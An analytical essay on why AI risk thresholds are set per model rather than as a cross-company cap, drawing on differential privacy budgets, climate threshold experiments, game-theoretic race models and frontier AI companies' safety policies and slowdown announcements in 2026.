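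Other industries do set limits on risk. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert discussion, gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have produced little incident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. But even the aviation figure is a rate, so the expected number of failures rises with the amount of flying. If aircraft flew 100 million hours a year at exactly that rate, there would be an average of one such failure every ten years, or two if flying doubled.

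The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July links safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns automated research, and Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a likely reason.

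It can be hard to tell whether even a single model has crossed such a threshold. An early version of the policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a kind of safety margin. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes that some of its tests were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. The company also wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

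Anthropic comes closest to considering a total in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and includes an overall assessment of risk. But a report on one company's models does not add up the risks from all companies. It also ends with a judgement about whether the benefits justify the risks, and sets no fixed limit on the total. The policy is about catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere.

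The policy also lets Anthropic argue that its models add relatively little to the risk other companies' models already create. A farmer could make the same argument about the farm's 100 kilograms of phosphorus. Every developer could be right that its own share is small while the total risk kept growing. The policy offers some protection. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

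The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also treats each model separately. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests and safeguards. They have to judge a model's overall risk as well as each separate risk, but the code does not cap the combined risk from different companies' models. The EU's AI Act does use a cumulative quantity, but it too is counted for each model separately. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

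These documents contain thresholds, margins and overall assessments, but no cap on total harm across companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that even within a single company, risks tend to be accepted one at a time, and the company's framework often includes no method for combining them. Combining these risks is difficult because they range from cyberattacks to a loss of public trust.

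*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes counting warning signs across companies. It borrows from bank regulation, in which regulators watch for trouble in the whole financial system as well as in each bank. An alarm would go off if, for example, the same way of getting round safeguards worked on models from two or more companies, or if several companies crossed a declared capability threshold in the same period. Warning signs are easier to count than harm, but counting them would not establish how much harm is too much.

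### A cap on lost privacy

Computing has a working example of a cumulative limit. Each table that a statistical office publishes about a population reveals a little about the people in it, and someone who combines enough tables may be able to work out an individual's answers. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise to the figures. It guarantees that changing one person's answers would change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but noisier figures.

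These losses add up. If one table has an ε of 0.3 and another has 0.5, the factors multiply to give e^0.3 × e^0.5 = e^0.8, so the two tables together have an ε of 0.8. The office can set a total, called a *privacy budget*, and stop publishing when it reaches that total. Ten tables at 0.1 each would use up a budget of 1. Someone who started out 50% sure that a person had a certain trait could then become at most 73% sure of it from that person's own answers.

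For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau had to protect people's answers while giving states figures accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. Test data from April 2021 used an ε of 12.2. After hearing from people who needed more accurate figures, a committee of senior officials chose 19.61 that June, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing. The factor e^19.61 is more than 300 million, so the guarantee for all the tables together is very weak in the worst case, although each table uses only part of the budget.

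The guarantee weakens smoothly as ε grows, so the committee had no danger point on which to base its choice and had to decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy. For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed people who used the method and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public register in which organisations would disclose their choices so that others could compare them.

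The census shows that people can agree on a total limit without knowing the threshold, but a cap on reliance on AI would be harder to set and enforce than a privacy budget. The census office can calculate the privacy loss from each table before publishing it, and can refuse to publish the next one. Nobody has a formula for how much judgement a person loses by asking a chatbot for advice, and no single office could refuse the next request. Even a privacy budget covers only one organisation's releases, so if two companies hold data on the same person, each can stay within its budget while that person's privacy losses add up across both.

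### Ten companies and one cap

Suppose somebody set a cap of 100 units on a harmful activity and divided it equally among ten companies, so that each may use ten units but is able to use 20. All the numbers here are invented. The dangerous threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each extra unit earns a company $10 million, and crossing the threshold would cost every company $500 million.

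A company that exceeds its share by one unit raises the chance of crossing the threshold by one percentage point. That adds $5 million to its own expected loss and $50 million to the expected losses of the whole group. The company still gains, because the unit earns it $10 million. If all ten companies reason this way and use 20 units each, they will certainly cross the threshold, and each will end up $400 million worse off than under the cap.

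The dividing line is 50 units ($500 million / $10 million). Researchers would have to halve the range of uncertainty before the companies would keep to the cap out of self-interest.

Competition makes the cap harder to maintain. Suppose each extra unit also takes $15 million of business from the other nine companies. Each extra unit is then worth $25 million to the company that uses it, and the dividing line falls to 20 units. The cap benefits the group as much as before, because the $15 million only moves between companies. With the original range of 100 units, a fine of more than $20 million per extra unit would remove the incentive to break the cap.

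The line does not depend on how much the public would lose. Even if crossing the threshold would cost society a trillion dollars, each company would count only its own $500 million unless courts or governments made it pay more.

The ten companies may also support a cap for reasons unrelated to safety, since a cap that left no room for newcomers would protect them from competition.

### When the warning comes from a rival

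In the laboratory experiments, warnings about the threshold came from researchers with no stake in the outcome. In an AI race, the first to see a danger may be a company that would benefit if its rivals slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this problem using two competing labs, each with a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

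Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they demand so much evidence before acting that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. If a lab discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse, its rival has reason to distrust what it shares.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger, and its rival would always report a danger it found. If the rival never raised false alarms, a warning would raise the lab's estimate to 100%. If the rival also raised an alarm half the time when there was no danger, a warning would raise the estimate only to 33%.

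In the model, a warning is most credible when the other lab is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem if one lab is far ahead, because it may see a new danger long before anyone else can check. Outside evaluators with access to several labs could help if the labs trust them.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) focuses more on what happens after a warning. Developers' policies govern their own decisions, such as whether to release a model, but barely address how companies and governments would respond together to a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response, and what resources they would commit. The authority running the registry would look for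 gaps and conflicts between the plans.

Mengesha supports the proposal with the climate experiments, but reads them too broadly. He writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment only uncertainty about the location had this effect. He also attributes the collapse to doubts about what others will do. Such doubts matter in a coordination game, and a registry could ease them. But when the range of uncertainty is too wide, a player gains by holding back even if everyone else is certain to contribute.

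A registry of plans would therefore help companies that already want to act together, but would not by itself make restraint worthwhile. Requiring companies to post bonds, another part of the proposal, might do so. Companies would lose their bonds if they failed to act when their own triggers were met, so a large enough bond would work like the fine in the ten-company example. Getting companies to post bonds would be difficult because, as Mengesha notes, they prefer to keep their triggers vague.

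An actual accident might not change the incentives either. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster makes the players more worried but doesn't reduce the winner's prize, so they keep racing, and under some beliefs they race faster. They slow down only if the disaster is bad enough to prompt new rules, such as liability for damage, that change what they stand to gain.

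### Can rivals slow down together?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found conditions under which two companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed. If the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both companies' profits. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research. Both are better off keeping pace if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above about 10% a year.

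The companies may race even when both would be better off showing restraint. When the risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing is not. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

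However, the model leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. In it, both companies know how far safety research has advanced and how the risk grows once they get ahead of it. If they disagreed about either, one might race while the other thought both should slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a less hopeful result for three labs competing for a commercial prize. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. The table compares four situations as AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts.

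| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops and the other two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule without that restriction | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if all three labs had to follow it. Requiring more safety work helps, but labs offset part of the gain by racing faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

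The 75% starting point comes from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The common rule without a time restriction would nearly stop capability research, but this result probably reflects the assumed danger more than it shows what governments should do. The comparison between one lab and all labs seems more useful than any single percentage in the table.

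### What companies did in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early policies from three developers. All three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' better ones where the cost was similar. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still choose to pause.

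Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. In its policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It admits that this has not happened yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

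Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could do harm goes further than a farm's complaint that cutting runoff alone is expensive. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk. But the model's three labs are equally careful about safety, so it cannot show what happens when the most careful lab falls behind. Conditional commitments are reasonable if the companies face a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each company can wait indefinitely for the others.

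In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would require. Critics objected that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

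Supporting a joint slowdown is easy until somebody has to slow down. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who did not know the threshold promised more than players who did, and then gave much less. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise competition law concerns.

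Some of Anthropic's other actions favoured speed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded by listing costly decisions that went the other way, including a delay to one of the company's models.

At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down on its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which sounds like a larger step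 than delaying training. HuffPost Greece adds in *Anthropic* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

The delay is evidence against the simplest prediction, that no company will slow down before its rivals do. Six weeks matters in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. But the delay does not test the early-warning model, because Anthropic was not responding to a rival's warning. It also has a fixed minimum length rather than a limit on a total, and a company can make up the lost time later.

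Amodei also called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent tests, give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and control the pace of development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal system could not block a model, whereas Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. But the government could not use this power to stop a harmless-looking model that passed its tests on the grounds that total harm from AI had become too large.

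### Where climate is a poor guide

Far fewer companies build the most capable AI models than countries emit carbon dioxide. A smaller group should find a cap easier to keep, because each member bears a larger share of the loss. In the invented example, if three companies shared the same total loss of $5 billion, the dividing line would rise from 50 units to 167. That is above the range of 100, so they would keep to the cap. But if each extra unit was worth $25 million because it also took business from rivals, the line would be 67 units, which is below the range, and they would break the cap.

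Models of AI races differ on whether fewer competitors are safer. In Gan's model, two labs race more slowly than three. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two rivals can be the worst case. His players choose how tightly to restrict a technology that causes a catastrophe beyond an unknown threshold. If the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and being stronger gives a moderate advantage, the best equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 2.6% with ten. The chance is lower with ten because a small increase in strength is less likely to bring victory when there are many rivals.

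The results differ partly because Polborn's catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. Once one player has loosened its restrictions, the others gain no safety by keeping theirs, so they follow. But when harm builds up from everyone's contributions, each company's restraint still lowers the total. Diffuse harms also depend on the millions of people and businesses that use AI, so having few developers helps only if those developers can control how much harm that use does.

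AI may also change too quickly for the methods that people use with climate. Governments can revise a carbon budget every year as measurements improve. In Gan's scenario, the whole period takes 18 months if labs race, and the second half of the progress takes about three months. A company that published a risk report every three to six months could go through that half between two reports. In the experiments with warnings halfway through, groups that had contributed too little early on often could not catch up.

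Those measurements are also much less controversial than any for AI. Countries argue about who should cut emissions, but they can use the same figure for carbon dioxide in the air. The OECD discussion left open how to measure AI risks and how to prevent companies from manipulating the measure. If a company's share of a cap depended on its own tests, it would have a reason to choose tests that made its models look harmless.

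The largest difference may be the private gain from leading. A country that burns more coal may gain some trade, but it does not usually take a market from others for good. To estimate how much the contest for such a prize adds to the danger, Gan removes it from the model. With the 75% starting risk, removing it closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if the labs still ignore the risk they impose on one another, but only 39% if they already take that risk into account. With a starting risk of 25%, the figures are 69% and 20%. The contest adds to the danger in all four cases, and better knowledge of the threshold would not remove it.
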